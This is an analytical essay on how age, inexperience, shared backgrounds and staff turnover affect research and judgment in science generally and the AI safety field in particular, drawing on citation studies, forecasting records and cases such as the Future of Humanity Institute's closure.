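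They also report that scientists criticise other people's work more as they get older, particularly the work of younger colleagues. However, their software counted every citation that contrasted or compared two results as criticism. Some of these comparisons were probably neutral, and some of the real criticism was presumably deserved.

In May 2026, the journal *Science* published a larger study by the same group with Yiling Lin. *New research shows scientific innovation narrows as scientists age* (Steimer, 2026) reports that the study covered 12.5 million scientists and separated two kinds of creativity. As scientists aged, they became more likely to connect ideas that nobody had linked before ("novelty") and less likely to write "disruptive" papers, which replace older work. Lingfei Wu, one of the study's senior authors, told Pittwire (2026) that older people are "just creative differently",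 not less creative.

The second finding depends on the disruption index. Suppose that i later papers cite a paper but none of its references, j cite both, and k cite only the references. The paper's score is

D = (i − j) / (i + j + k)

The disruption index assumes that when a paper replaces its predecessors, people stop citing them. Larrègue and Gingras (2026), in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, show that a few citations can be enough to make a paper look disruptive. If only three later papers count towards the score, two that cite the paper without its references and one that cites both, the paper scores 0.33, although nobody would call it a breakthrough.

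Larrègue and Gingras also reanalysed the study's data by country. Iraq (57.5 percent) and Nigeria (56 percent) had the highest shares of disruptive papers. China had 26.9 percent, even though its researchers had been publishing for about as long on average. Larrègue and Gingras think it far more likely that the index partly measures citation habits that have little to do with originality than that Iraqi scientists make breakthroughs at twice the Chinese rate.

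The same criticism weakens a policy argument in the *Science* study, which links the end of mandatory retirement for American professors in 1994 to a shift towards citing older work. Larrègue and Gingras found that references had been getting older for decades before 1994 in both Britain and the United States, with no visible break that year.

*Generalization and the Rise of System-level Creativity in Science* (2025) reports several related indices, all of which fell as scientists aged. Those closest to disruption fell most. The decline in these citation measures is therefore probably real, but its implications for research quality are much less clear.

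### New to the field or young

Nearly all these large studies measure career age, the number of years since a person's first publication. A 45-year-old engineer who publishes a first paper this year therefore has a lower career age than a 30-year-old who first published at 20. Much of the evidence for the benefits of youth may actually be evidence for the benefits of being a newcomer.

*Beginner's Charm* (Kamal and Baten, 2025) examined 29 million papers and found that teams with a larger share of first-time authors scored higher on disruption. The pattern held in all 19 disciplines and all eight decades studied. But the correlation was only 0.11, so the share of beginners accounts for about 1 percent of the variation in disruption between papers. Papers by teams with many beginners received fewer citations overall, although their most disruptive work did well.

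Kamal and Baten's results conflict with the *Science* study on one point. They found that teams with many beginners combined sources in more unusual ways, whereas the *Science* study found that this kind of creativity increases with experience. The two studies measured unusual combinations differently, and one looked at teams while the other looked at individual careers. Until someone reconciles the results, it would be unwise to assume that either beginners or veterans are better at connecting ideas.

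The studies also differ on whom beginners should work with. *Age and the Trying Out of New Ideas* (Packalen and Bhattacharya, 2019) searched 20 million biomedical papers for recently coined terms. Younger researchers used new ideas more often, and papers with a young first author and a more experienced last author were the most likely to try them. In biomedicine, the first author usually does most of the work and the last author leads the laboratory. In Kamal and Baten's data, beginners did best with colleagues who had been publishing for one to ten years, and less well with more senior ones.

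Both results could be true, because using a new laboratory technique soon after its invention is different from writing a paper that makes others stop citing earlier work. BioEd Online notes that Packalen and Bhattacharya measured willingness to adopt new ideas, not creativity, and that the newest scientists were an exception to the pattern. A beginner may need an experienced colleague to recognise which new tool is worth learning.

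Older researchers can also become newcomers again. Lin, Risha and colleagues (2026), in *The Longevity of Innovation*, measured how quickly scientists move into new fields as they publish. If F is the number of fields a scientist has worked in and N is the number of papers, then roughly

F ∝ N^β

Herbert Simon, who worked in psychology, economics and computer science, had a β of 0.72, while Giovanni Abbiendi, a specialist in physics, had a β of 0.23. At those values, a tenfold increase in papers would multiply Simon's number of fields by about 5.2 and Abbiendi's by about 1.7.

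Among scientists with careers of at least 40 years, the quarter with the highest β were about as likely to write a highly disruptive paper late in their careers as the most specialised quarter were at the beginning of theirs. The high-β quarter also published less. The result suggests that decline with age is not inevitable, but it relies on the disputed index, and people who change fields may have been more original from the start.

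*Old and Connected versus Young and Creative* found that in biomedicine, researchers close to an innovator were most likely to adopt the ideas of young people, while more distant researchers were most likely to adopt the ideas of people in mid-career. An unknown 25-year-old with a good idea may therefore need an older colleague's help to spread it beyond their immediate circle.

### How much there is to learn in alignment

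Alignment researchers often call their field "pre-paradigmatic", meaning that it has no settled problems and methods that everyone has to learn first. If they are right, the burden of knowledge should be light and young people should reach the frontier quickly. Several facts support this. The language models that most technical researchers study are only a few years old. ARENA teaches the basic technical skills in four or five weeks, but only because participants already know some mathematics and programming. Anthropic's fellows discovered subliminal learning, the transfer of traits between models through seemingly unrelated data, during a temporary placement.

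Computer science as a whole also suits people who don't know the older literature. Cui and colleagues found that its references were the most recent of any field they examined, averaging about seven years old, compared with nearly 13 in mathematics. A theorist working on the foundations of agency therefore probably has more old material to learn than someone testing the latest model.

However, the comparison with quantum mechanics is limited, because the young physicists of the 1920s could check their theories against precise measurements, and a wrong theory would usually fail quickly. Many questions in alignment have no such test, and the TASTE experiment showed that even experienced researchers often disagree about which of two safety proposals is better. When mistakes come to light slowly or not at all, researchers may have to rely more on experience to avoid them. This is an inference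 from how the two fields work, since no study of age has compared fields by how quickly they expose errors.

The amount a newcomer has to learn is also growing. Someone who read one interpretability paper every working day would need more than two years to finish the 657 that *A genealogy of AI safety* counted for 2025. Most of them will not matter for long, but researchers have to work out which ones will. Physics laureates made their discoveries at much older ages after the quantum revolution of the 1920s, once there was a new body of theory to master. If alignment develops in the same way, people who join in ten years will need longer to get started than today's recruits.

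AI could slow or reverse this. A model that can find and explain the relevant papers reduces the time a newcomer spends on them, which in Jones's terms shortens training without moving the frontier closer. This would help older entrants at least as much as younger ones, because they have less time to retrain. If AI agents can absorb new literature in minutes, learning new ideas quickly may also become less valuable in a junior researcher.

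### Concepts, experiments and the value of a mentor

Among Nobel laureates, theorists peaked four years earlier than experimentalists. If the same pattern held in alignment, today's technical researchers, most of whom do empirical work, would do their best work a few years later than people in the small, philosophical field of 2010. This difference has limited bearing on alignment because it is small compared with the nine-year gap between even the youngest group of laureates in the table above, who averaged 36 when they did their prize-winning work, and the median MATS fellow, who is 27.

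Alignment experiments also differ from those that won most Nobel prizes. A biologist may wait months for a result, while the AI agents in Anthropic's study of automated researchers could train a small model in half an hour. A young person can therefore run many experiments quickly and learn from each one. Some of the best experiments also depend more on a simple idea than on accumulated knowledge. In the work on subliminal learning, for example, the main step was to ask whether a preference could pass through a list of numbers. Such work is empirical, but it resembles the conceptual work at which young people have done well.

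Other tasks depend more on knowledge that builds up slowly. Someone designing an evaluation that a government will rely on needs to know how earlier tests failed and how an AI company might respond to the result. Age is probably more of an advantage here than in finding a surprising property of a small model. The field needs both kinds of work, so the question of whether alignment favours the young may be too broad to have a useful answer.

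Fellowships already try to combine youth and experience. MATS pairs people at the start of their careers with established mentors, much like the young first author and experienced last author in Packalen and Bhattacharya's study. The comparison is encouraging but imperfect, because those senior biomedical authors often had many years of experience in their field. AI safety has few veterans, so mentors may have joined only a few years before their fellows.

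People from other professions could supply some of what is missing. A 45-year-old entrant has no attachment to established alignment ideas and has 20 years' experience of how projects go wrong. Evidence on outsiders and scientists who change fields suggests that such people can bring new approaches. But they still have to learn enough machine learning to be useful, and this held back many of PIBBSS's first fellows. A sensible arrangement would pair an experienced newcomer with a junior researcher who already knows the tools, so that each could supervise part of the work.

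A young workforce doesn't guarantee openness to outsiders. Azoulay and colleagues found signs that newcomers entered a subfield less readily where collaborators were closely connected or the work relied on a narrow set of methods. AI safety may have the same problem because it is small and relies heavily on references and the opinions of established experts. If a few respected figures, whatever their age, discourage people from questioning the leading approaches, recruiting more young people would do little to make the field more open.

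MATS could test some of this. It already records mentors' ratings, fellows' earlier experience and later publications. It could ask independent researchers to judge the resulting work without knowing who did it, then compare teams by the age and tenure of both fellow and mentor. Mentors choose their fellows, so the comparison would not be a fair experiment. But where two suitable mentors were equally happy to take the same fellow, MATS could assign the fellow to one of them at random to test whether an experienced mentor makes a difference.

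## How youth and similar backgrounds affect judgment

People in AI safety also have to decide which research agendas to pursue, whom to fund, what to tell governments and how to run organisations. They could decide badly because they have little experience or because their experience is similar. These problems often occur together in AI safety, but a group can have either one without the other. For example, ten engineers who have all spent 30 years at the same company have a lot of experience, but most of it is similar.

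Inexperience does the most harm when one person makes a decision and nobody checks it. For example, a manager who has never dismissed anyone may put off a necessary dismissal for months, regardless of where the rest of the staff went to university. Similar backgrounds are most harmful when people rely on one another to notice mistakes. A field can survive many bad choices of research agenda if researchers choose different agendas, but if they all make the same bad choice, nobody is working on the alternative.

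Inexperience and similar backgrounds can both weaken grantmaking and policy advice. A junior grantmaker may misjudge a founder, and a team that shares one view of AI risk may overlook a category of projects. An adviser who has never worked in government may propose a rule that no agency could enforce, and colleagues who all studied computer science may not notice the problem.

### How much a group of similar people is worth

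Suppose that n people estimate the same quantity. Each person's error has variance σ², and any two people's errors have a correlation of ρ. The error of their average then has variance

σ² · (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

For m people with independent errors, the variance would be σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent people the group is worth:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

| People in the group | Worth at ρ = 0.05 | Worth at ρ = 0.2 | Worth at ρ = 0.5 |
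|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.2 | 2.8 | 1.7 |
| 20 | 10.3 | 4.2 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 16.8 | 4.8 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 19.6 | 5.0 | 2.0 |

The formula goes back to Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*. A group of any size is worth at most 1/ρ independent people, because averaging cancels individual errors but not shared ones. At ρ = 0.2, a field that grows from 20 people to 1,000 gains the equivalent of less than one independent opinion. *Odds Law* (2026) derives the same limit for votes.

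Shared errors also make agreement a poor sign of truth. If 14 advisers are each right 70 percent of the time and err independently, all 14 will be wrong about once in 20 million questions. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) simulates advisers who tend to err together. With a correlation of 0.2, all 14 are wrong about once in 2,000 questions, and with 0.5, about once in 66. People don't seem to allow for this. In the experiments reported in *Aggregation of Opinions Based on Correlated Cues and Advisors* (Budescu and Yu, 2007), agreement among advisers was one of the best predictors of people's confidence, but the overlap in the advisers' information didn't affect it.

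Adding someone whose errors differ from the group's can improve its judgment more than adding someone more accurate. If four grantmakers' errors each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.5 with one another, the average of their judgments has an error variance of 0.625. A fifth person just like them would reduce it to 0.60, while an equally accurate outsider with independent errors would reduce it to 0.44. The outsider would reduce it as much as the fifth insider even with an error variance of 5, or typical errors more than twice as large. *When Is a Crowd Wise?* (Davis-Stober, Budescu and colleagues, 2014) reaches the same conclusion more generally and finds that the ideal addition is someone who tends to err in the opposite direction from the group. The benefit depends on the group giving the outsider's opinion equal weight, which insiders may be reluctant to do.

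### What makes errors similar

Nobody appears to have measured ρ for AI safety researchers, but a model by Broomell and Budescu, in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, indicates what would raise it. They treat an expert's opinion as a weighted average of several pieces of information plus random noise. Opinions become more alike when experts weigh the information in similar ways and when the pieces of information point in the same direction. If two experts see the same information and weigh it identically, the correlation between their opinions is

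1 / (1 + δ)

δ is the variance of the noise divided by the variance of the opinion without noise. If δ is 0.25, the correlation between two experts' opinions is 0.8. This overstates how much their errors coincide, since good experts agree partly because they are both right.

Courses give researchers information, and mentors and funders influence how they weigh it. Student groups teach from related syllabuses, MATS chooses mentors largely on the opinions of established experts, and one foundation probably provides well over half of the field's philanthropic funding. A researcher who weighs the evidence very differently from established experts and funders may struggle to find a mentor or a grant. Discussion also makes views more alike, because people give more similar estimates when they see one another's first.

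Inexperience, by contrast, lowers the correlation between researchers' opinions, because beginners' opinions contain more noise. That noise partly cancels out when the opinions are averaged. Beginners lose this advantage if they respond to their uncertainty by copying a mentor.

Experienced safety researchers' initial choices in the TASTE experiment matched only slightly more often than chance, so ρ may be low for judgments about which safety proposal is better. But people who disagree about that can still share assumptions about which proposals are worth writing.

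### Insularity and deference

*Big Picture AI Safety* reports 17 interviews with AI safety experts, held between March 2023 and February 2024. When asked about the field's mistakes, eight said it was too insular. Some thought it had dismissed researchers who study AI's present harms, and others thought it had neglected academia or the social sciences. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield argued that many safety researchers misunderstand human values because they don't consult social scientists, who see norms as the product of people's interactions rather than a fixed list.

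Four interviewees thought that too many people adopt the views of a few leading figures. One of them, Ole Jorgensen, suspected that many defer without realising it. Jamie Bernardi worried that AI policy rests on the judgement of very few people, because the field now has a major voice in it.

Three interviewees said that for years the field underestimated what public outreach and government policy could achieve, which may have been a shared error with large consequences. Bernardi attributed this to a distrust of governments among rationalists, the community around the LessWrong forum. Holly Elmore suspected that people wanted the solution to be technical because they enjoyed technical work. If she is right, recruiting more people with the same tastes would not have corrected the mistake.

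The counts don't show how common these opinions are, because the interviewer chose people partly for their seniority and the diversity of their views, could not interview anyone from MIRI, and did not cover every topic in every interview. The interviewer also found more disagreement than expected. Seven people thought the first human-level AI would closely resemble the language models of the time, and four leaned towards something quite different. Seven accepted to some degree the standard story in which a misaligned system takes control, while two explicitly rejected it. The field's members have not all drawn the same conclusions from its main ideas, even though those ideas may come from a small group.

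### Junior people with large budgets

Grantmaking is the clearest case of inexperienced people making important decisions. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that foundations often fill these jobs with "quite junior talent" and leaves open whether this is the best arrangement. In May 2026, Coefficient Giving's recruitment post *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* told applicants that they would probably direct more than $30 million in their first year, and possibly more than $100 million.

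In the comments, the foundation's recruiter wrote that generalist roles often suit people straight out of university. Four such recruits had directed a lot of money and contributed to strategy within 18 months. This shows that they became productive quickly, but the amount they gave away doesn't measure how well they chose. Junior staff also influence more than individual grants. In *Three things that surprised me about technical grantmaking*, another grantmaker there calls the foundation's technical strategy underdeveloped and invites junior colleagues to help develop it.

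A bad grant can be harder to catch than bad research. A comment in *What's the case for hiring more grantmakers* points out that an organisation can review research before releasing it, but a busy manager can't easily check a grantmaker's judgement.

A grantmaker in AI governance who had started young gave Zurek three arguments for hiring young people. The first was that senior people are usually more valuable elsewhere. The second was that commitment and initiative don't depend on experience, so it is usually better to hire someone young who has both and allow time to learn. The third was that years of political advocacy teach less than one might think, because advocates rarely find out which of their actions worked.

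The first argument is reasonable while senior people are so scarce, but the other two are in tension. If advocates learn little because the results of policy work are slow and unclear, a young grantmaker, who is one step further from those results, will probably learn even less. The third argument still weakens the case for replacing young policy grantmakers with veteran campaigners.

### When experience improves judgment

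Daniel Kahneman was known for studying errors of judgment, and Gary Klein for studying the skill of people such as fire commanders. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the two psychologists found that they mostly agreed about when experts learn from experience. Experience produces reliable intuition only if the situation contains regular clues to what will happen and people have enough practice and feedback to learn them. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, add that the feedback must be immediate and accurate.

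Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet these conditions, and some could recognise infections before blood tests did. Political forecasters don't meet them, and the psychologist Philip Tetlock found that experienced experts predicted long-term political events no better than untrained newspaper readers. In an earlier review of many professions, James Shanteau found expertise among test pilots, accountants and livestock judges, but poor performance among stockbrokers, intelligence analysts, college admissions officers and personnel selectors. Admissions officers and personnel selectors do much the same work as people who choose fellows and grantees, so long experience of selecting people doesn't guarantee skill at it.

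Feeling certain of a judgment doesn't make it accurate either. As a young officer in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell who would do well. Results from the training school showed that the assessments were almost worthless.

Some experience is misleading. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early 20th-century physician who often sensed that a patient was about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands, and so spread the disease he had predicted. A large foundation risks a milder version of this error, because its approval can attract the donors and staff who make a project succeed.

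A person can be expert at one part of a job and not another, as when an auditor judges unpaid invoices well but signs of fraud badly. In AI safety, someone who trains small models can see within hours whether an idea worked, and a manager finds out within months that staff are leaving or a budget is running out. Someone who writes a policy paper or a research agenda may wait years to learn whether it was right, or never find out. Because people learn less from experience without such feedback, experience should help a great deal with experiments and management but much less with choosing an agenda. Similar backgrounds do the most harm in that choice, and appointing older leaders from the same circle would not solve the problem.

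Evidence of bad management in AI safety is mostly anecdotal. The clearest link to inexperience is the complaint, in the interviews on mid-career entry, that operations teams are untrained. Zurek suspects that many leaders of AI safety nonprofits are or were researchers, partly because founders usually need a research record to win funding. Research talent is a weak sign of management talent, but when a researcher reluctantly becomes the leader, outsiders see only that the job is filled and not that the researcher was reluctant to take it.

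### Forecasts as a test of insiders and outsiders

Forecasts about AI are one of the few ways to compare the field's judgment with that of outsiders, because some can be checked within a year or two. Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. The general public and superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events) underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Events have moved 70 to 90 percent as fast as in *AI 2027*, an aggressive scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and others.

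Conventional credentials in AI did not ensure accurate forecasts. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading conferences, the median forecast was that AI would solve an open mathematics problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. AI did so within two years. Todd, who was more optimistic than most, had put the chance of this happening by the end of 2027 at 7 percent.

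A larger comparison found a similar result for AI but not overall. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers 38 questions from a 2022 tournament with 169 participants. On four AI benchmarks, superforecasters gave the actual results an average probability of 9.7 percent, while experts gave them 24.6 percent. Across all 38 questions, which included climate technology and weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate.

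Adding outsiders does not always improve a forecast. Both groups erred in the same direction on AI, so averaging their probabilities gives about 17 percent, which is less accurate than the experts' forecast alone. Outsiders help only if their mistakes differ from the insiders', which a different career does not guarantee.

Some forecasts of AI progress were accurate. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the median forecast for FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, was 40 percent and the result was 40.7 percent. The median forecast for Cybench, a cybersecurity test, was 20 percentage points too low.

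AI safety forecasters have done worse outside technology. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) reviews Kokotajlo's 2021 essay about the years to 2026. The essay correctly predicted chatbots followed by AI agents, but wrongly predicted a surge of AI propaganda and an internet split into ideological blocs. *AI 2027* predicted that China would centralise its AI companies by mid-2026, but they still compete independently. The field has many computer scientists and few political scientists, which might explain these errors. Politics is also harder to predict, as the experts Tetlock studied found. Either way, a good record of predicting AI capabilities is little reason to trust someone's political advice.

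These comparisons show that the field would have judged the speed of AI progress less accurately if it had deferred to superforecasters. None of them breaks the results down by age, so they aren't evidence that young people forecast better.

### Reviewers, boards, mixed teams and scorecards

Outside review is probably the easiest remedy to try. A commenter on Coefficient Giving's advertisement noted that funders in other fields routinely use part-time external reviewers, though independent specialists may be hard to find in AI safety. Reviewers should write down their opinions before hearing anyone else's, to keep ρ low. They are likely to help most with questions that other professions understand better than AI safety researchers do, such as how an agency would enforce a rule or whether a budget is realistic.

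An advisory board can look more independent than it is. If five advisers have the same background as the staff and ρ is 0.5, the board provides less information than two independent advisers would, and its unanimous approval may make the staff too confident.

More funders would help only if they made their decisions independently. The Survival and Flourishing Fund hires temporary grantmakers who spend a month or two choosing projects. Coefficient Giving's recruiter commented that Coefficient already supported many of the fund's grantees, and that he sometimes knew of reasons to doubt others. Another commenter suggested that Coefficient share such information. This would probably prevent some bad grants, but it would also make the two funders' decisions more alike.

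Mixed-age teams are most promising for management, where people learn the most from experience. They reduce shared errors only if the older members come from elsewhere, because a 50-year-old who has spent a decade in the same offices as the juniors may think much as they do. Juniors may also defer to an older colleague, so it makes sense to ask the juniors for their views first.

Grantmakers could get faster feedback by recording, for every grant, the probability that the project will hire its first researcher or publish its evaluation within a year. One commenter suggested recruiting successful forecasters as grantmakers, although superforecasters' record on AI is a reason for caution. Funders can also get a cheap second opinion from AI systems, which now equal or beat the best human forecasters on standard questions, according to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026). It is still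 unclear whether these systems are as good at conditional questions, such as "what will happen if we fund this?"

Comparing individual grantmakers would take years. If one grantmaker's predictions come true 70 percent of the time and another's 60 percent, each must make about 350 predictions for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. That would take seven years at 50 grants a year and one prediction per grant. Ten junior and ten senior grantmakers could make enough predictions to compare the two groups within a year, but the test would measure only how well they predict near-term results. In the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, accuracy on short-term questions had almost no correlation with people's estimates of long-term risk, so a good record would not show who is right about the dangers of AI.

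## Turnover and institutional memory

Institutional memory is the knowledge of past work, decisions and failures that an organisation or field keeps when people leave. Papers and archives preserve the written part, such as results, while mentors and long-standing teams preserve what nobody wrote down, including tacit knowledge, the skill people pass on by working together. A record of past forecasts and grants is useful only if later staff know it exists and understand why people made the choices they did.

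Short placements weaken institutional memory. A fellow might spend the first three weeks of a 12-week fellowship on a training method that turns out to be unstable. She then switches to one that works and writes a paper about it without mentioning the failure. After she leaves, a new fellow who has the same idea will probably lose three weeks too, unless their mentor remembers to warn him.

### Newcomers and departures

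Fast growth and frequent departures both reduce average tenure, but only departures remove knowledge. A fast-growing field still has the people who remember its earlier work, although more newcomers need their time.

Suppose that n people know why a project failed and that they leave independently at a constant rate d. The chance that none of them remains after t years is

(1 − e^(−dt))^n

The table compares two fields after five years, both with an average tenure of 3.6 years. One doubles in size every three years and loses about 5 percent of its people a year, while the other doesn't grow and loses about a quarter of its people a year (d = 0.28).

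| People who know why the project failed | Chance that all have left the growing field | Chance that all have left the field with high turnover |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22% | 75% |
| 3 | 1% | 43% |
| 10 | Almost 0% | 6% |

AI safety as a whole is probably closer to the growing field, since most former fellows seem to stay. Individual organisations can lose people much faster, and student groups lose nearly everyone within a few years. The formula also assumes that people leave one at a time, but if a whole team closes, its organisation can lose everyone who knows something at once, even if that is ten people.

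### A handover at Oxford

*Mistakes I made running an AI safety student group* is a former organiser's account of a year in charge of Oxford's group. The organiser took the job mainly because nobody else seemed willing. The group had recruited technical students who thought research was more interesting and higher-status than organising, so it had few good candidates to lead it.

The organiser kept the previous year's overall plan without examining it much, assuming that smarter people had already worked it out. The handover apparently did not include enough of the reasoning behind the plan for a successor to judge when to change it. For example, talks took a lot of effort, and the most committed members were happy to have social events without talks. The organiser was slow to cut back on them, partly because they had never decided what evidence would justify it.

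The next handover went very well, which the organiser attributes to luck. This account is one organiser's recollection, which the others had not checked, but handover problems seem to be common. *What university groups may be doing wrong in leadership succession* reports that effective altruism groups often grow and then lose momentum or become inactive, and that changes of leadership seem to contribute. Organisers are often told to start looking for a successor 12 to 18 months before they leave, so someone who runs a group for only one year would have to start before taking over.

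New university groups can face turnover almost immediately. Two students in their final undergraduate year founded the AI safety group at the University of British Columbia, according to *Lessons learned from starting an AI safety university group*. More than 50 people took part in its programmes in the first year, when the founders were about to graduate.

### The end of two research teams

The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford lost most of its people before it closed. Anders Sandberg, who worked there from its early years, describes its history in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024). The institute had about 40 staff at its peak, shortly before the pandemic. In 2020 Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy stopped it from hiring and raising money, and lead researchers and many junior researchers gradually left. In late 2023 the faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining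 contracts, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024.

Much of the written record survives. Ough writes in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* that a landing page and a four-paragraph statement replaced the website on the day the institute closed. Sandberg's history often cites the Internet Archive's copies of the old site. The institute deposited that history in Oxford's research archive four days before the closure (Future of Humanity Institute, 2024).

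More of the institute's knowledge survived through its people than through its documents. Its governance team left the university in 2021 and became the Centre for the Governance of AI, so its members could keep working together. Others took their knowledge to new nonprofits. But Oxford lost a place where philosophers, computer scientists and biosecurity researchers discussed one another's work every day. One member told Sandberg there is "no cookie-cutter template" for replicating the institute, because it depended on rare people and a particular intellectual culture. The member thought this culture had partly spread to other communities.

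The institute had accepted high turnover even in good years. It gave people two- or three-year contracts and offered extensions to perhaps 30 percent of them. This let it take chances on unusual candidates, but must also have left much of its institutional memory with a few long-serving staff.

OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team in May 2024, a month after the institute closed. The team was meant to keep artificial general intelligence from turning on humanity. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned, and Leike had struggled to get resources for the team. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Dissolves ‘Superalignment Team,’ Distributes AI Safety Efforts Across Organization* reports that other members had left in the preceding months. OpenAI told Axios that it was integrating the work more deeply into its research teams and had begun doing so weeks earlier (*OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands*,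 2024).

OpenAI kept the remaining staff, and anyone can still read the team's published papers. It made co-founder John Schulman the scientific lead for alignment, but he left for Anthropic that August. Leike had already joined Anthropic, so some of the knowledge OpenAI lost stayed in the field. Outsiders can't tell which unpublished results or abandoned plans OpenAI lost track of. Safety researchers who moved to other teams may have taught their methods to more colleagues. But researchers on separate teams have less reason to remember the whole agenda, including why the group rejected the alternatives.

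### Interpretability's forgotten literature

Interpretability researchers have repeated others' earlier work. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) traces the history of two communities that study the inner workings of language models. The older one grew out of natural language processing, was publishing by 2016 and held its first dedicated workshop in 2018. The newer one has close ties to AI safety. It began with image models and moved to language models around 2021, mostly without engaging with the older community.

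Probes, for example, are simple models that researchers train to read a property, such as a word's part of speech, from a language model's internal activity. A probe's success does not by itself show that the language model represents that property. By 2019, the older community had found that poorly designed probes could appear to extract more information from random representations than from trained ones. Researchers responded with better baselines and with causal tests, in which they change the internal activity and check whether the model's output changes.

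The newer community later adopted linear probes and sparse autoencoders, which Saphra and Wiegreffe argue have many of the same weaknesses. Recent proposals to check sparse autoencoders with causal tests echo the earlier debate. Newcomers could easily miss that debate because popular guides often start their reading lists in 2021 or 2022.

Saphra and Wiegreffe have both published in the older tradition, so they have some stake in its getting credit. Defenders of the newer work reply that its detailed accounts of mechanisms gave deeper insight, according to *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025). Saphra and Wiegreffe also credit the newer work with a real advance, the discovery of "induction heads". These are parts of a model that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and use what followed it to help continue a repeated pattern. Ignorance of the older literature evidently did not prevent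 good research, though it probably wasted some effort. That ignorance arose because few newcomers had a mentor who knew the experts, not because the experts had left, as in ordinary turnover.

### Bomb designers and ordinary firms

Nuclear weapons provide an unusually detailed test of how far written instructions can replace experienced people. *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) argues that if designers stopped work and trained no successors, a later generation would have to partly reinvent the bomb. The study draws on interviews with nearly 50 current and retired weapons laboratory staff and compares the histories of several national programmes. A version of it appears in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*.

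The Soviet Union had a detailed description of the first American bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs but took four years to build a copy, slightly longer than the original project. The British had more than 20 people who had worked at Los Alamos, the American laboratory, and still needed five years. They could not stop the explosive charges from shrinking unevenly while setting, so they filled the gaps with adhesive tape.

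Some of the delay arose because the Soviet Union had to build an atomic industry after a devastating war, and because Britain had less money and fissile material. MacKenzie and Spinardi also concede that the first tests outside the United States all seem to have succeeded, which counts against the idea that only personal contact can pass on the skill. Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, adds the example of the cyclotron, an early particle accelerator. Physicists had published papers about it, but only people who had already built one could build another elsewhere.

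AI safety researchers can share much more of their work in usable form than nuclear weapons designers can, because a stranger can download code and rerun it. The two fields are more alike in their reliance on judgement. Weapons designers insisted that even their best computer models could not replace it, and said they had learned it from experienced colleagues and by taking part in tests. In a newspaper article, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, Mackenzie and Spinardi estimated that the United States had no more than a few dozen fully experienced designers. AI safety researchers need similar judgement to tell a real effect from a bug, and the field is short of people who have time to teach it.

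Research on ordinary firms suggests that turnover does less harm on average. Hancock, Allen and colleagues (2013) combined earlier studies in *Meta-Analytic Review of Employee Turnover as a Predictor of Firm Performance* and found a correlation of −0.08 between turnover among managers and firm performance. The correlation between turnover and measures of quality and everyday (not AI) safety was −0.12, which corresponds to about 1.4 percent of the variation between firms. Even this may overstate the harm, since people also leave firms that are already doing badly. But an average across firms is a poor guide to the harm a six-person nonprofit suffers when it loses the only employee who understands its evaluation code.

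### How quickly knowledge dates

Turnover can also help an organisation keep its beliefs accurate. James March's *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (1991) simulates an organisation with a shared "code" of beliefs. Employees gradually adopt the code, while the code shifts towards the beliefs of employees who are more accurate than it is. Each fact about the world has a 2 percent chance of reversing in each period. If nobody ever leaves, everyone comes to agree, the code stops improving, and its accuracy eventually falls to chance. If each employee has a 10 percent chance of being replaced in each period, the code stays moderately accurate.

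Recruits in the simulation know less than the people they replace, but the organisation benefits because their beliefs are different. This benefit would be much smaller if it hired people who already agreed with it. AI safety programmes that favour applicants with familiar views and research backgrounds may therefore suffer the disadvantages of turnover without gaining much from it. *Exploration and Exploitation Revisited*, a later simulation, also found a low level of turnover beneficial. However, March's model leaves out the main danger, the loss of institutional memory, because the organisational code survives intact no matter who leaves.

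The same assumptions show how much old knowledge is worth. If a yes-or-no fact reverses with probability p each year, the advantage of a once-correct belief over a guess shrinks after t years to

(1 − 2p)^t

of its original size. If p is 0.2, half of the advantage has gone after about 16 months. If p is 0.02, that takes 17 years. These rates are only illustrations, but the first could describe knowledge of which prompts make a model misbehave or which software library is fastest. A newcomer who has never learned last year's answers has nothing to unlearn.

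Other knowledge goes out of date much more slowly. An argument that failed because of a logical error still fails. Officials may distrust an adviser for years after a false alarm. The Future of Humanity Institute neglected its relationship with its faculty and kept an informal structure for too long as it grew. Sandberg acknowledges that managers outside academia already knew that organisations must change their structure as they grow.

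Many research findings contain both knowledge that goes out of date and knowledge that lasts. Researchers still need to compare a probe with a random baseline, even though the recurrent networks they probed in 2016 are obsolete. Researchers in a young field are likely to notice quickly that their tools are out of date, but they may take much longer to notice that they have forgotten a reason for caution.

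### Ways to preserve more

Some student groups have started to pool what they know. For *AI Safety University Organizing*, organisers wrote retrospectives of about two pages on their groups' aims, structure and activities. About 15 organisers then voted on 21 claims drawn from the retrospectives and discussed eight, mostly the controversial ones. This process preserves disagreements as well as recommendations, which would have helped the Oxford organiser, but the votes only record opinions, not what worked.

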